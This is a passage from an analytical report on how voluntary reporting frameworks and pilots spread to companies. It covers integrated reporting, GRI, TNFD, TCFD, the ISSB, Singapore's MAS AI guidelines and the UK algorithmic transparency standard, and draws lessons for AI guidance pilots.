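The totals are also a poor measure of how closely companies followed the framework. Of the reports in the database, 61% did not explicitly mention it. These reports generally had little integration, and they most often borrowed the description of the company's business model, commonly as a diagram of how it "creates value". The other 39% followed the framework much more closely. An organiser that counted every report could announce a much larger number, but most of the reports counted would follow the framework only loosely.

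### What became of the framework

The IIRC no longer exists as a separate body. In June 2021 it merged with an American organisation that set sustainability standards for investors (Lopes, Bovane and Penela, 2023, *Up until the consolidation on the IFRS Foundation*). Five months later the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, launched a board for sustainability standards and announced that it would absorb the merged body.

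This could greatly help integrated reporting, because the IFRS Foundation has far more influence over company accounts than the IIRC ever had. But the new board writes standards mainly for investors, while integrated reporting was originally meant for a wider audience. Izzo, Russo and Risaliti (2025), in *Integrated Reporting, Stakeholders' Perspective and Sustainable Disclosure*, warn that this shift could marginalise integrated reporting. Lopes and colleagues also find its place in the new arrangements unclear, though they cite other researchers who think it may continue to prosper.

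The framework therefore had a powerful new owner, but its role was still unclear. The same could happen to AI guidance if a standards body took it over. The organiser would benefit from agreeing beforehand which recommendations the new owner will keep and who will keep measuring their use.

### How the Global Reporting Initiative grew

GRI began in Boston in 1997 as a project of Ceres, a coalition of investors and campaign groups, and the Tellus Institute, a research organisation. It published draft guidelines in March 1999. According to the news site edie, 21 companies signed up to test them, while GRI (2000) later put the number at "two dozen". The first full edition came out in June 2000. *The Rise of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI)* (Brown, de Jong and Lessidrenska, 2007) lists 31 companies that tested that edition while GRI worked on the next.

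Some companies seem to volunteer for one pilot after another. The chemicals company BASF and the Brazilian cosmetics maker Natura were among the 31, and both later joined the integrated reporting pilot. Microsoft and National Australia Bank also joined the integrated reporting pilot, and later tested Australia's AI principles. A series of pilots may therefore reach fewer new companies than the participant lists suggest.

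A Tellus Institute adviser told edie that the Japanese brewer Kirin had used the 1999 draft guidance without being one of its testers, and Kirin then became one of the 31. This is some evidence that the guidance spread beyond the pilot, although a company that seeks out a draft in its first year is hardly typical.

Use of the guidelines grew slowly at first. In June 2001, GRI (2001) listed ten organisations whose reports the guidelines had newly influenced, including one of the 31 testers. GRI relied on companies to inform it, so there may have been others. After the second edition appeared in 2002, Leipziger's *Global Reporting Initiative* counted 313 companies in 31 countries.

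Recent figures are far higher, but they vary widely with the choice of companies and the definition of use. GRI (2024) reports the results of a survey by the accounting firm KPMG. In *The State of Sustainability Reporting*, Huchet-Bodet and Pérez Ludeña used software to search the reports of every listed company they could find with annual revenue of at least $250 million. GRI (2026) published their results in June.

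| Companies | Year | Share using GRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World's 250 largest | 2024 | 77% |
| 100 largest in each of 58 countries | 2024 | 71% |
| 14,682 large listed companies, counting any mention of GRI | 2025 | 40% |
| The same companies, counting only formal use | 2025 | 23% |

A company formally uses the standards if it states that it follows them or publishes an index showing where its report covers them. Use rises steadily with size, from 28% of the smallest fifth of the listed companies to 58% of the largest fifth. A survey of well-known companies would therefore greatly overstate uptake in the rest of the market.

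Not all of the increase since 1999 is due to GRI, either. One of GRI's leaders, quoted by Global Policy Forum, said that about 35% of the world's largest companies were already publishing environmental reports in 2000. GRI gave these companies a common format, and using it may have meant reorganising an existing report rather than disclosing anything for the first time.

### Why companies took up GRI

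Brown and colleagues attribute GRI's rise mainly to the coalition behind it and to how its founders presented the idea. The founders offered a single format that would save everyone effort, since a company could write one report for many readers, and investors, unions and campaigners could get information that was easier to compare. They avoided open argument about what the reports were ultimately for. This helped keep the coalition together but left companies and campaigners with conflicting expectations.

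Investors applied some direct pressure. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Washington Symposium Attracts the World* reports that 39 of them asked chief executives to adopt the guidelines and prepare sustainability reports for 2000. Accountants also had a reason to help, because they could sell checks on the reports. By 2024, 54% of the companies in KPMG's survey of 58 countries paid for an independent check of their sustainability information. Companies probably also imitated their peers, but Kirin is a single case, and companies in the same industry face the same investors and regulators.

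Governments have had a visible effect in some places. GRI (2024) counts 477 government and other official policies that refer to its standards, of which six make them compulsory and 127 recommend them. In Taiwan, where the standards are now mandatory, 95% of large listed companies use them, compared with 23% in the United States and Canada. Differences in countries' investors, industries and earlier reporting habits could also explain high uptake.

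Since all these pressures grew together, it is hard to separate their effects, and harder still to isolate the effect of the two dozen testers. The pilots may have made the guidelines easier to use, which would have helped every later reporter. But integrated reporting had the larger pilot and ended up with far fewer American users. Two frameworks are too few to establish whether a pilot's size affects adoption, but they give an organiser little reason to think that adding participants will increase it.

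GRI also had resources that few AI pilots have. Brown and colleagues report that it received more than $5 million in early foundation grants and that over three thousand people contributed to the third edition alone. GRI is still revising and promoting its standards more than 25 years after the first test. A one-year AI pilot that publishes a report and disbands would be quite different.

Use of GRI fell from 42% of large listed companies in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Huchet-Bodet and Pérez Ludeña attribute the decline in Europe to new EU reporting standards and the decline in the United States to politics and uncertainty about the rules. In the EU, 68% of the companies still report on their effects using GRI, the EU's own standards or both, so some of the practice has moved from voluntary guidance into law. But an American company that stops using GRI may just be reporting less. An organiser should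 therefore keep measuring the underlying practice as well as mentions of its own guidance.

### Whether companies changed more than their reports

A company can follow either framework without polluting less or treating its workers better. Brown and colleagues summarise the most relevant evidence on GRI, an early survey of 107 multinationals done for the World Bank and its private-sector arm. In that survey, 36% of the companies named GRI, unprompted, when asked which standards or forums most influenced their practice of social responsibility, including decisions on investment and purchasing. Only the ISO 14000 family of environmental standards ranked higher, at 46%.

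An unprompted answer is better evidence than agreement with a statement in an organiser's questionnaire. But the companies were still describing themselves, and "influence" could mean that GRI changed which figures they collected rather than what they bought or built.

There is more research on integrated reporting, but it is no more conclusive. Izzo and colleagues reviewed 170 empirical studies from 2012 to 2023 and grouped them under adoption, quality, outside checking and efficiency. They found that integrated reporting's role in sustainability remains controversial and that the evidence is mixed on whether it meets the needs of anyone other than investors.

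Lopes and colleagues found that companies were larger, less profitable and worth more on the stock market after adopting it than before, but those with better reports were not worth significantly more than the others. Market value is a poor measure of conduct, as is the money raised by the FCA's sandbox firms.

The most direct evidence of symbolic adoption comes from *Integrated reporting in France*, which analysed the integrated reports of French companies from 2013 to 2016. The companies disclosed only positive information and almost entirely left out natural capital, one of the framework's six categories. A company could therefore publish an integrated report without admitting to any problem, so the number of such reports is nearly worthless as a measure of conduct. The study doesn't prove that conduct stayed the same, because a company could have cut its pollution without writing about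 it.

To detect whether companies changed their conduct, researchers need a measure that doesn't come from the companies' own voluntary reports. They could study 33/50, the American programme on toxic chemicals, because factories had to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they had joined. Few such records exist for AI. An organiser that wants to know whether its guidance reduced bias in hiring software may have to arrange the same independent test for participants and their competitors.

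## Judging early-adopter schemes for climate and nature reporting

GRI and the IIRC tested their frameworks with volunteers and then counted the reports that followed. Two newer frameworks, one for climate and one for nature, also asked organisations to put their names on a public list. Both lists grew quickly, and both frameworks have since influenced international standards, so organisers of AI guidance may well want to copy them.

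### How an early-adopter list works

An early-adopter list names companies that have publicly promised to start using some guidance by a certain date. The list usually opens after the guidance is final, so, unlike a pilot, it can't improve the guidance. It is meant to persuade other companies that using the guidance is becoming normal.

A company gets credit when it signs, before it does the work. Suppose a company joins a list in 2027 by promising to publish its bias tests by 2029. The organiser can count it as an "adopter" for two years before it has tested anything.

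A promise to report by a set date is still worth more than a general endorsement, because anyone can check whether the company has published something by then, though the date adds very little if nobody does. The organiser could make checking easier by publishing how many of each year's signatories reported on time, reported late or never reported.

### From 320 names to more than 830

The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) is a group of 40 business and finance leaders, launched in 2021 with the support of the G20 group of large economies. It wants companies to tell investors how they depend on and affect nature. A drinks company, for example, might report which of its bottling plants are in places running short of water. The TNFD recommends 14 disclosures, covering governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets.

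The TNFD published the first draft of its reporting framework in March 2022. More than 200 companies and financial institutions tested the drafts before the final version came out in September 2023. The TNFD then asked organisations to commit to using it, and named the first 320 in January 2024.

| Date | Organisations on the list | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 320 | |
| October 2024 | 502 | 182 |
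| July 2025 | 620 | 118 |
| November 2025 | 733 | 113 |
| September 2026 | 802 | 69 |
| October 2026 | over 830 | about 30 |

The first three totals come from TNFD's status report (2025), published two years after the final recommendations, and the fourth comes from its November statement (2025). The last two come from Sustainability Online's *TNFD reporting doubles to more than 1,000 organisations* (2026) and Holder (2026), in *TNFD*.

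The list grew fastest in the months before international conferences. It gained 113 names in about three months before the UN climate conference in November 2025, then only 69 in the next ten months. Growth picked up again just before the UN biodiversity conference in October 2026. Most reports under the Hiroshima framework also came during campaigns. This pattern suggests that companies join more because they are recruited than because they copy one another, although some may have decided earlier and waited until more people would notice.

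### Rapid uptake or hardly any

Uptake of the TNFD framework appears to have been rapid. The TNFD's list of adopters more than doubled in under two years. By July 2025 an AI-based search had found over 500 reports that followed the framework at least partly, and these made an average of 8.7 of its 14 disclosures. By September 2026 more than 1,000 organisations had reported, twice as many as a year earlier. The list included a quarter of the banks that regulators consider most important to the world's financial system. *Future Prospects of the TNFD* (Goldner, 2026) describes the growth as "significant market uptake", but Goldner is the TNFD's chief executive and has an interest in presenting it favourably.

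One can just as easily argue that hardly any companies have adopted the TNFD's framework. *TNFD Releases Inaugural Status Report* (Morrison, 2025) cites a finding by the G&A Institute, a consultancy, on the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest American listed companies. Of those that published sustainability reports, 1%, or about ten companies, applied the framework. Even if all of the 1,000 or so companies worldwide that report using it were among the 14,682 large listed companies in the recent study of GRI, they would make up only 7% of that group, compared with 40% for GRI.

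Both cases are factually correct, but the first relies mostly on counts of volunteers and the second on evidence from whole markets. Geography explains much of the remaining difference between them. The TNFD's search found 553 reporters, including 301 in Asia and the Pacific, 170 in Europe and 45 in North America. Goldner says Japan has more adopters than any other country. A Japanese company could therefore find plenty of competitors to imitate, while an American one would find far fewer.

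Uptake is also uneven within Asia. Eco-Business' *Only one in 10 South Korean listed firms discloses nature-related risks* reports that most of the companies disclosing on nature provided little measurable information. A wider study from the National University of Singapore found that about half of the top companies in Asia-Pacific saw nature as a business issue, but only one in five made it a priority, according to Eco-Business' *Half of Asia-Pacific's top firms see nature as a business issue*.

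The total also depends on what counts as a report. BusinessGreen's *TNFD* (2026) says the 1,000 organisations had published "some level" of disclosure in line with the framework, and in the 2025 search one disclosure out of 14 was enough to count. *Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice* (Ciftci and Pollard, 2026) started from only 478 TNFD reports published between March 2022 and June 2026. That collection may be incomplete, but the gap is large enough that an organiser should publish its counting rule with the count.

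Companies also report more complete disclosure than outside checks find. In the TNFD's survey, 36% of respondents that had made any of the disclosures said they had made all 14, while the AI-based search put the figure at 11%. The survey probably attracted companies that were keener to disclose, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The TNFD often quotes the total assets its adopters manage, $26 trillion at the latest count. This is all the money those institutions manage, not the amount they invest with nature in mind. The organiser of an AI scheme could produce a similarly large figure by adding up the users of every company on its list.

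### Whether the first 320 kept their promise

The first 320 organisations promised to report for the 2025 financial year at the latest. Companies generally publish those reports during 2026, so the deadline should have passed for nearly all of them. There appears to be no public count of how many kept their promise.

The totals don't show whether the adopters kept their word. There are now more reporters than names on the list, but the TNFD found in 2025 that several hundred reporters had never joined. If that means at least 200 of the 542 reporters its search found, no more than about 340 of the 620 adopters had reported by July 2025. The other 280 or so had not necessarily broken a promise, because many still had time left. The search covered about 7,000 companies and may also have missed some reports.

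The list also keeps changing. Organisations on it in November 2025 had until the 2026 financial year to report, so the total always includes newcomers whose deadlines haven't arrived. An investigator would have to look for a report from each of the 320 original organisations. This would be the most direct test of the scheme, and it would probably take only a few weeks.

Even if every adopter reported as promised, that would not prove that the list had changed anything, because organisations that already planned to report had the least reason not to sign. The organisations that reported without signing are more interesting. The number of reporters doubled in the year to September 2026, while the list grew by only 29%. Even if every adopter had reported, about 200 reporters would not be on the list. They adopted at least part of the framework without the publicity that comes with joining, as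 one would expect if the practice were spreading.

There are two other explanations, though. First, the EU's reporting standards reflect all 14 of the TNFD's disclosures, so a company that has to follow those standards can add a table, as the TNFD encourages, showing where its report matches the TNFD's framework. Second, many companies were already reporting on parts of the subject. In Bloomberg's data on 16,885 companies, nearly 6,900 published figures on water and nearly 7,600 on waste. Some of the new reports may therefore contain little new information. An investigator could check this by comparing what the same companies published before 2023 and afterwards.

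### What supporters of the climate framework disclosed

The TNFD modelled its framework on an older one for climate. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. The TCFD published its final recommendations in June 2017, with 11 disclosures in four groups similar to the TNFD's. More than 4,800 organisations had registered as supporters by October 2023. Unlike the TNFD's adopters, they did not have to promise a report by a particular date.

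That month the TCFD published its last status report. Of the large companies it reviewed, 58% made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% made all 11, more than five years after the TCFD issued its recommendations.

The increase from 18% to 58% is large, but the two percentages don't show how much of it was voluntary, because governments were making climate reporting compulsory at the same time. New Zealand passed a law in 2021, and from April 2022 the UK required more than 1,300 of its largest companies to report. Even companies in countries without such laws could expect them.

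The TNFD claims in its status report that nature reporting is ahead of climate reporting at a comparable early stage, but this depends on which companies are counted. The report compares the TCFD's figure of 18% for 2020 with the 75% to 87% of nature reporters that made at least five disclosures. The 18% is a share of all 1,365 large companies the TCFD reviewed, including those that disclosed nothing, whereas the TNFD's figures leave out companies that made no disclosures. If 87% of the 542 reporters in the AI-based search made at least five disclosures, that is about 470 companies, or 7% of the 7,000 or so in the search, which would put nature reporting behind. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the 7,000 probably include smaller companies and the TNFD's recommendations had been out for less time.

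In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) tested whether companies that supported the TCFD disclosed what it recommends. They trained a language model called ClimateBert on thousands of sentences about climate risk to recognise passages that matched the recommendations, then used it to analyse the disclosures of more than 800 supporters. They concluded that the support was mostly "cheap talk" and that companies disclosed the easier items. Supporters described their governance and risk management more readily than their strategy, metrics and targets, which give investors more information about the money at stake. For example, a company can explain which board committee discusses climate change without disclosing whether a factory is likely to flood.

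Classifying a company's sentences with a model doesn't show whether they are true, or whether the company has taken action such as moving a factory. The sample also included only supporters, so it can't show whether other companies disclosed even less. But the method is a much better test of a supporters' list than counting the supporters, and an organiser of AI guidance could use something similar on the companies that sign up.

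Companies reporting on nature show much the same preference. Depending on the source, 66% to 90% of them described how they manage nature-related risks, but only 44% to 51% disclosed their targets and their progress towards them. EY (2025), an accounting firm, scored companies on how many of the TNFD's recommendations they addressed and how closely they followed them. For governance, companies scored 87% on the first measure and 31% on the second. For strategy, they scored 72% and 23%.

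Scenario analysis, in which a company works out how it would cope with different possible futures, is one of the harder requests to meet. Ciftci and Pollard found it in 127 of their 478 reports, or 27%. Even in the 29 stronger examples they examined closely, the results were not always clearly connected to management decisions, and too many companies seemed to present existing activities as a response to the new requirement.

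The TNFD would reply that it told companies to start with what they could manage and add more later. This is reasonable advice, and the early pattern doesn't prove that companies will stop at the easy items. By 2026 more than 100 organisations had published a third annual round of disclosures, and there was evidence that they disclosed more over time. The average across all reporters fell slightly, but this could be because newcomers disclosed less. If 500 newcomers averaging 7.7 disclosures joined 500 organisations averaging 8.7, the overall average would fall to 8.2 without any organisation disclosing less. However, the organisations still reporting after three years are probably the keenest, so they are a poor guide to what the newcomers will do.

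None of these figures measures harm to nature. World Benchmarking Alliance's *From laggards to leaders* (2026) gives a rough idea of practice among large companies in general. The 750 companies it assessed averaged 17 out of 100 on nature. This can't show whether the TNFD improved practice, but the practices the benchmark measures are almost certainly still unusual.

### How both frameworks reached the standards board

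The IFRS Foundation, which took over integrated reporting, also runs the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). In 2023 the ISSB issued the standards IFRS S1, on sustainability in general, and IFRS S2, on climate. IFRS S2 incorporates the TCFD's recommendations.

The standards bind companies only where a government or regulator adopts them. By November 2025, nearly 40 countries and other jurisdictions were adopting or otherwise using them. The WBCSD, a business association, has published a guide based on the first year of mandatory reporting.

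The TNFD is following a similar route, but with a weaker result so far. In November 2025 the ISSB decided to start work on nature disclosures. The board would draw on the TNFD's recommendations, metrics and guidance, according to Accounting Today's *ISSB to take over work of TNFD on nature-related financial disclosures*. The TNFD agreed to finish its current technical guidance, start no more, and support the ISSB. In a survey of 100 investors earlier that year, 77% wanted a dedicated nature standard based on the TNFD.

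The ISSB chose a "practice statement" instead. According to the IFRS Foundation (2026), it would explain how to provide the nature information S1 already calls for, without changing the requirements of S1 or S2. A company can comply with the ISSB's standards without using it but, according to the IFRS Foundation's *The proposed way forward for nature*, a jurisdiction can make it compulsory. The pensions magazine IPE reports that the ISSB also sees the statement as a possible step towards a full standard.

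Not all nature-related reporting is voluntary, though. ESG Today's *ISSB Decides to Develop Non-Mandatory Nature-Related Reporting Requirements* quotes the ISSB's chair, Emmanuel Faber: "Providing material nature-related disclosures is not optional; IFRS S1 already requires that." A company that applies S1 must therefore report a water shortage that could affect its finances, but it doesn't have to follow the new statement when it does so.

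In July 2026 all 12 members of the ISSB agreed to give the public 120 days to comment on the draft (IFRS Foundation, *Biodiversity, ecosystems and ecosystem services*, 2026). The ISSB has since published the draft, and ICAEW, the accountancy body, has asked its members for their views by 18 December (*Two weeks to feedback on ISSB plans to improve nature disclosures*, 2026). The comment period should end in early 2027, so neither a final text nor a nature standard exists yet.

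Thailand's securities regulator is already preparing to require companies in the SET50, an index of 50 large listed companies, to disclose nature-related risks and opportunities from the 2027 reporting year, according to bangkokbiznews (2026).

### Changing companies and supplying the text of rules

The climate framework clearly supplied the text of later rules. It is much less certain that signing up changed what its supporters did, or that their example changed other companies. An organiser needs to assess the effect on rules separately from the effect on companies, because the two call for different evidence.

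It is easier to prove that guidance supplied the text of a rule than that a list of early adopters changed companies directly. The former often only requires comparing the two documents, while the latter requires comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't, before and after signing. It is therefore tempting to use guidance's influence on a rule as evidence that the list changed companies.

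A compulsory rule can also reach many more companies. Thailand's will cover 50, whether or not they volunteered. But requiring companies to report may not change anything else they do. New Zealand's compulsory climate regime seems to have improved the reports. The country's regulator, the FMA (2026), found that they were clearer and disclosed greenhouse gas emissions better, but that companies still struggled to assess and disclose physical risks such as floods.

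Singapore and South Korea both delayed their climate reporting rules because companies weren't ready, according to Eco-Business. Years of voluntary reporting by well-known companies had evidently not prepared enough of the others.

It is also unclear how much the lists of adopters helped to get the text into the rules. A large number of adopters may have reassured the ISSB that companies could use the framework, and the TNFD publicised its totals alongside the ISSB's decisions. But the G20 had backed both task forces from the start. The TNFD also built its framework on the TCFD's structure and worked with the ISSB while both were still new, so the text was easy to adopt. With the same backing, the framework might still have made it into the rules with half as many adopters.

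The pilots probably made a more practical contribution. A standards board takes less risk in adopting a text that more than 200 organisations have tried than one that nobody has used. This gives organisers of an AI pilot a reason to involve the relevant standards body before the pilot starts, and to test the recommendations in a form that the body could use.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

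Investors gave companies a reason to report on climate and nature. A bank that has lent to a farm, for example, wants to know whether the farm will run out of water. Fewer outsiders have asked for information about AI so far. Bogen and colleagues found that companies that use AI are still largely unfamiliar with the Hiroshima framework, so a developer may win few customers by reporting under it. A list of early adopters of AI guidance might therefore grow more slowly than the TNFD's, or attract mainly companies that want to influence regulators.

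Climate reporting also had a fairly settled measure, since companies can express their greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes. Nature is harder to measure. In 2022 the TNFD found more than 3,000 nature-related metrics in existing standards, and it eventually recommended 14 for all companies. Common measures of the state of nature arrived only in October 2026, three years after the TNFD's recommendations, according to Nature Positive's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched*. AI is probably closer to nature than to climate in how hard it is to measure. Larkfield's bias score depends on which groups it compares, which jobs it tests and which version of the software it uses, so two companies could report the same score and treat applicants quite differently.

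Auditing is a related problem. An accountant can check an emissions figure against fuel bills. Companies and investors have told the TNFD that they lack nature data good enough to satisfy an auditor. Someone checking an AI company's report would need access to the system, which the company may have replaced before the report comes out.

The timescales also differ. The climate framework took about eight years to go from its task force's first meeting to an international standard, and the nature framework has taken five years to reach a draft. A recommendation on how to test one kind of AI model could be out of date in much less time. A recommendation to keep dated records of tests, or to name the person who can stop a release, would be more likely to remain useful.

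## Carrying guidance to companies that did not volunteer

Governments made climate reporting compulsory, which extended the climate framework to companies that had never signed up to it. Law is one of five ways tested guidance can reach companies outside a pilot. An organiser can do much of the first of the five itself, but for the other four it has to persuade others to act.

| Route | What the organiser must do | Which companies it reaches | How it fails |
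| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying and shared know-how | Publish free material and pass it on through the industry's own networks | Companies already looking for help | Companies learn of the practice but have nobody to run it |
| Contracts | Write model clauses and persuade large buyers to use them | Suppliers to those buyers | The buyer never checks the supplier's answers |
| Technical standards | Bring results to the committee before it closes the text | Companies whose customers or regulators ask for the standard | Nobody asks for it |
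| Supervisors' expectations | Give the supervisor a tested text and evidence from firms of different sizes | Every firm it supervises, and indirectly their suppliers | Firms decide that little of it applies to them |
| Law | Give legislators tested wording and evidence of what it costs to follow | Every company within the law's scope | The scope is narrow, or companies comply only on paper |

### Copying and shared know-how

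The best evidence on how a practice spreads between companies comes from American programmes to prevent pollution. In *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2012) used differences in when states started their programmes and how they designed them, and found that the programmes reduced the average factory's annual toxic releases by 11–15%. Information passing between factories significantly increased the reductions. It spread mainly through industry networks, and physical proximity mattered less.

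An organiser with a small budget should therefore probably speak at the hiring-software industry's conference before holding a regional workshop for businesses of every kind. Trade associations, shared suppliers and consultants who specialise in one industry are useful for the same reason. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. American factories had to report their toxic releases, so a manager could see which competitors were improving, but nobody publishes comparable figures for hiring software.

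Learning about a practice is also much easier than keeping it going. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of new letters and emails to residents, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. The cities ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. From 2021 the researchers asked every department involved whether it had kept using the new version.

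The cities had kept the tested change in only 27% of cases. That is low, given that the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the lawyers had already approved them. The strength of the evidence made little difference, as cities kept 30% of the versions that clearly worked and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse.

By far the best predictor of whether a city kept a change was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities kept 14 of 21 such changes (67%), but only 6 of 52 new messages (12%). After most trials of a new message, the city stopped sending anything. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has the staff and routine to send it again, while a new letter needs someone to arrange both. The comparison was not randomized, so departments may have cared more about the messages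 they already sent, but the gap was similar when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

For Larkfield, the fictional seller of hiring software, this suggests adding the bias test to the checklist that engineers already complete before a release. A new ethics committee would be easier to announce, but the company could probably drop it more easily too. City staff also said it would help them most if their leaders made the change a priority. They rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful, which is a concern for an organiser who plans only to publish a report and circulate it.

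Information can still change what outsiders do. DellaVigna and colleagues cite research by Jonas Hjort and others in which Brazilian mayors became more likely to adopt a reminder letter to taxpayers after learning that one had worked elsewhere. Their own reanalysis suggests the information had more effect in cities that were already sending reminders. So an organiser might start with companies that already test their software, for example for security, and ask them to extend those tests.

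### Contracts

A customer can require a practice that a supplier would never copy from a competitor. If one large employer refuses to buy ranking software without a dated bias test, Larkfield has to run the test or lose the sale. Since Larkfield sells the same software to everyone, its other customers also get tested software without asking for it.

After Australia's pilot, Telstra began to question its AI suppliers about training data and bias. Public bodies can do this on a larger scale. After piloting its impact assessment, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a contract template and model clauses for government agencies that buy AI. These could reach any company that wants to sell to an agency, including foreign companies that have never heard of the pilot.

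A small buyer has much less power. An employer with 50 staff can't dictate terms to the developer of a leading AI model and may have to accept the standard contract. Large buyers can fail too if they take a supplier's word without checking it, as many organisations in Fifth Quadrant's Australian survey seemed to do.

A useful clause therefore names the record that the supplier must hand over and the person who will read it. It would also help if buyers used the same clause, because Larkfield could answer one set of questions properly but might leave 300 different questionnaires to a sales assistant. The organiser can check whether the route works by counting the contracts that include the clause, the suppliers that refused it and the records that buyers rejected.

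### Technical standards

A technical standard is a detailed text, agreed by a recognised body, on how to do or measure something. Most standards are voluntary, so turning guidance into one may only replace one optional document with another. The selection problem also remains, as it did with the environmental standard ISO 14001.

A standard gains force when a contract or a law refers to it, as some countries' laws now do with the international climate standard. The organiser's job is to find out when the standards committee will stop accepting changes, and to submit the pilot's results before then as proposed wording with the test evidence attached.

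Review by a standards body can also catch problems that volunteers missed. Before the UK made its algorithmic transparency record compulsory for central government, an Open Standards Board reviewed it, and representatives from across the public sector checked whether it suited wider use. That gave people outside the pilot a chance to object. On most committees, though, only organisations that can spare an expert for several years get that chance, so a standard may suit large companies better than their smaller competitors.

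### Supervisors' expectations in Singapore

A supervisor is a regulator that continuously oversees particular firms, as bank regulators do. Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), took eight years to move from voluntary principles to AI guidelines for every financial institution.

MAS wrote its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency with the industry in 2018. The next year it began working with a group of firms, the Veritas consortium, on how to apply them. By February 2022 the consortium had 27 members, and Mondo Visione reports that the group had released a checklist, an open-source toolkit and five papers on assessment methods. Banks outside the consortium could use all of these.

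MAS reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, that December. According to the paper, most of the banks had updated their policies and adopted central principles for responsible AI. Most also kept an inventory of where they used AI. But MAS chose the banks and was looking for good practices to share, and the paper uses words such as "most" and "some" instead of giving counts. It is therefore weak evidence about a typical insurer or a small broker.

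When MAS consulted on guidelines in November 2025, it found that firms' AI risk management still varied in maturity, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Free tools and the example of 27 firms had evidently not brought all firms to the same level.

MAS issued the final text on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that it covers all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028. MAS had first proposed a 12-month transition, so firms gained an extra year for the life cycle controls, which are probably the harder part.

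The volunteers were still useful. A later consortium of 24 members wrote handbooks on AI risk management, which include case studies from individual institutions. According to the law firm Linklaters, MAS's industry partners intended the handbooks to accompany the guidelines. Case studies alone give a firm no reason to act, but they are much more useful to a firm that has to satisfy its supervisor by a deadline.

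The guidelines should also affect companies that MAS does not supervise. Financial institutions will be accountable for AI that outside companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Banks therefore have a reason to question their software suppliers, and the handbook covers how to assess suppliers and write contracts with them.

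The main weakness is that each institution decides how to meet the expectations based on the nature and scale of its AI use. A small firm therefore does not have to build a large bank's bureaucracy, but a reluctant firm can conclude that hardly anything applies to it. The expectations do not take effect until October 2027, so researchers can still record what firms outside the consortium do now and ask them again in 2029.

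### The UK's algorithmic transparency record

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is an unusually clear example of a voluntary scheme that became a requirement. Public bodies fill in its template to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government published the standard in November 2021 and revised it after a pilot. In February 2024 ministers announced that central government would have to use it, and the rollout began in March.

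| Stage | Date | Published records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the pilot and voluntary use, as the requirement began | May 2024 | 6 |
| About a year into the requirement | May 2025 | 59 |
| After the deadline for government departments | April 2026 | 125 |

The first two figures come from Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reports 53 new records in 12 months and a total of 59. The third comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*.

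About two and a half years of piloting and mostly voluntary use therefore produced six records, and the next year produced almost nine times as many. Government was using more AI by then, and a central team was asking each organisation to list its tools, which would have increased the number of records even without a requirement. But these two changes seem unlikely to explain most of such a sudden rise.

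The pilot was useful because it improved the template that everybody then had to fill in. The team revised the template again under the requirement, after more than 50 records, to better suit ready-made tools and large language models. Voluntary use may also have grown alongside compulsory use. In the months before May 2025, ten of 36 new records came from local government and the devolved administrations, which the central requirement did not cover.

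All of this evidence comes from public bodies, and companies may behave differently. The most senior officials in each department approved the requirement, and their staff had to carry it out. Nobody can give a whole industry that kind of instruction without a law, although a supervisor or a stock exchange can come close. Johannesburg's exchange, for example, put integrated reporting into its listing rules.

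A requirement can also produce documents that are of little use. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or told readers little, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Their recommendations include publishing all the statements in one place, as the UK does with its records, and considering what should happen to agencies that don't comply (Region, 2026).

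### A minerals pilot with a law on the way

In July 2010 the US Congress ordered listed companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups were profiting from mines. The OECD then tested its guidance on mineral supply chains with companies in 2011 and 2012. In August 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, issued the detailed rule. It required companies that had to investigate where their minerals came from to follow a recognised framework, and the commission accepted the OECD's guidance as one.

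The guidance thus reached companies that had never joined the pilot. The pilot can't have caused the law, because Congress had passed it the year before. But the regulator needed a workable text, and the OECD had one that companies were already trying out. Participants also had more reason than most volunteers to take the pilot seriously, since many would soon have to do the work anyway.

### Safety frameworks before and after California's law

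A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will test them for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic has had one since 2023. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Some of that was probably successful copying. But leading developers had also signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by 2025 California and New York were working on laws. A company that expected a legal duty had good reason to publish its framework early.

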